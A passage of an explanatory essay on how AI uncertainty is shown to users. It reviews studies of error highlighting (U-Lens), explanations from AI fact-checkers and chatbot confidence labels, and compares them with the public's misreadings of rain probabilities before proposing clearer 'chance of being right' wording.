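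This comparison favours the edit method because the researchers built it from corrections to the same code they tested it on, so it came close to marking known errors. A working product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet, perhaps by learning from programmers' past edits, and its predictions would be worse. The experiment shows that people respond to highlights on plausible errors, and that token probability is a poor way to find those errors.

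The better highlights scored only 3.9 out of 7 for usefulness. One programmer couldn't tell whether to delete the highlighted code, add to it or rewrite the whole line.

### A claim, a reason and a next step

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this complaint for long written answers. It also starts from signals such as token probabilities, but uses a small statistical model to convert them into the probability that a piece of text is factually supported. Mei and colleagues fitted this model to 7,059 words, sentences and passages from 150 answers, after a language model with web search had judged whether each was supported. The score depends on how often similar pieces of text were judged unsupported, so a rare synonym should cause less alarm than it does in word shading.

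U-Lens ranks the doubtful items in a list beside the answer. Clicking an item opens a card that describes what might be wrong, why it is worth checking and what to do next, such as searching for a source or asking a follow-up question. U-Lens can also mark a possible conflict between two statements, which would not show up in any single word's probability.

In the test, 18 people aged 18 to 26 prepared background material for an imaginary teammate. Each person checked one answer with U-Lens and another with a simpler display, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same statistical model. Participants could make up to five checks on each answer, then wrote a note on what they had found.

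| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time, in minutes | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on text with no error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand, out of 7 | 5.6 | 3.9 |

All these differences were significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens therefore helped people find errors to check, but there is no firm evidence that it helped them judge what they found. People followed its main recommendation in 48% of their checks, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

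U-Lens marks smaller pieces of text than the labels do, ranks them and adds explanations. The study compared only two versions with 18 participants, so it can't show which of these changes mattered. The ranking may account for much of the saving, because people no longer had to choose five sentences from a long text themselves.

Several participants worried about the text U-Lens left unmarked. One said if an error appeared in such a sentence, "there is no way I would verify" it. Six felt that jumping between marked items broke up their reading. The task results cover only the five checks and the note, so they don't show how many errors people missed elsewhere. A fair test of any highlighting would also count those errors.

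### Explaining the doubt instead of the verdict

A reason for doubt might be useful even without a ranked list. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people who used an AI fact-checker. The system gave verdicts on eight claims, and half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants saw the verdict, the system's certainty as a percentage and two documents they could open, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

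One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a control group read only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage. The method for explaining uncertainty comes from *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). It finds pairs of phrases in the claim and the documents that agree or conflict and affect the model's certainty, then has the model describe how these agreements and conflicts affect it.

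| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Neither explanation reliably changed how often people used the verdicts. Participants who received an explanation of the uncertainty accepted the fewest wrong verdicts, which slightly favours explaining it, but they also accepted the fewest right ones. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

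Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. People who had an explanation were less likely to open all the documents, much as people shown step scores clicked links less. In both experiments, people partly relied on an account of the system's reasoning instead of looking at the evidence. The documents opened beside the claim, and the researchers suggest that this easy access is why people read them more than the web links in earlier studies.

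One of the claims was that a windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system judged it "False" with 31% certainty. According to the explanation, the certainty was lower partly because the phrase "never generate" in a document matched the claim. But the phrase came from a denial that a professor had said this. A careful reader could conclude that part of the doubt came from a misreading and give it less weight, which nobody could do with the percentage alone. Some participants, however, found such explanations contradictory and confusing.

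If the 31% were the probability of "False", the system should have answered "True", the only other verdict. The researchers had computed certainty from the entropy of the probabilities of the two verdicts. One simple conversion, subtracting the entropy in bits from 1, would turn an 82% probability of "False" into a certainty of 31%. A participant who read the 31% as the chance that the answer was right would then have underestimated that chance by 51 percentage points.

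### Percentages, labels and sources

People disagree about what such numbers mean even when the wording is familiar. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

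The researchers then showed 5,151 US adults a picture of one exchange with a chatbot, about caring for a plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with one of these:

- no indicator
- a label of high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing the sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

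The indicators made little difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Both averages are above the midpoint, so a low-confidence warning did not lead most people to think the answer was wrong. People trusted answers with labels or source icons slightly more than answers with percentages, although most of those interviewed had said they preferred percentages. The format people prefer may therefore not be the one they trust most.

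After the ratings, the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct and asked about trust again. The differences between indicators disappeared, and trust depended far more on correctness than on anything else. On average, trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence.

The experiment assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, and each person saw only one exchange. It therefore measures first impressions and can't show whether people would learn to use an indicator that was usually correct. Slightly higher trust in labels isn't an advantage, because half the answers were wrong.

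### What a percentage must come with

The same confusion affects weather forecasts, which have given the public percentages for decades. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that phrase means. The standard meaning is that 3 out of 10 days like today are followed by a day with rain. New York was the only city where a majority chose this meaning. In *What Does a 30% Chance of Rain Mean?*, Gigerenzer reports that most people in Berlin think it will rain for 30% of the time, or seven to eight hours, and others think it will rain in 30% of the region.

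More experience with forecasts may help, but it doesn't remove the problem. Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* reports a later study of 450 American college students by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues. Joslyn concluded that only about half the population knows the standard meaning of a percentage chance of rain.

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion to forecasts that give a probability for a single event without specifying the class of events it refers to. Listeners then supply a class themselves, such as hours or districts. People misread "85% confidence" in the same way. Someone who thinks it means that 85% of the answer is accurate is treating it as a share of the sentences, much as the Berliners treated the chance of rain as a share of the hours.

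A chatbot that gives a percentage therefore needs to explain what it refers to. "Chance of being right" is a clearer label than "confidence", but in a long answer the chatbot also needs to identify which claim the percentage applies to. An answer about Ocella, for example, can be right about oestrogen and wrong about side effects.

Users also need to know which cases a confidence figure covers. In GBH's *Pop quiz: 20 percent chance of rain, do you need an umbrella?* (2014), the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg describes one way to forecast rain: find 1,000 past days with similar weather and count how often it rained the next day. If it rained after 200 of them, the chance is 20%. The result depends on which days count as similar, just as a model's accuracy depends on which questions are counted. A model might be right on 92% of all questions, 80% of medical questions and 65% of questions about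 drug approvals. Someone asking about spironolactone's approval should see the last figure.

A narrower class matches the question more closely but contains fewer cases. If 14 out of 20 similar answers were right, the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. With 140 out of 200, the range is about 63% to 76%. Developers should use the narrowest class with enough checked answers, and show the count so that users can see how much evidence there is.

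A bad sentence for the spironolactone answer would be:

> This answer has a confidence score of 70%.

It doesn't say what the 70% counts, where it comes from or what the user should do. A better one, with invented numbers, would be:

> In a test on 200 similar questions about drug approvals, 140 answers with this score were right, so it's worth checking that the official label lists acne before relying on this answer.

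This sentence states the outcome and the cases, and it points the user to a document that can settle the question. An app can only show it if its developers have run such a test, because a model writing the sentence unaided might invent the counts. The developers would also need to run a new test whenever they changed the model. No experiment has compared these two sentences, so it is an informed guess that users would do better with the second.
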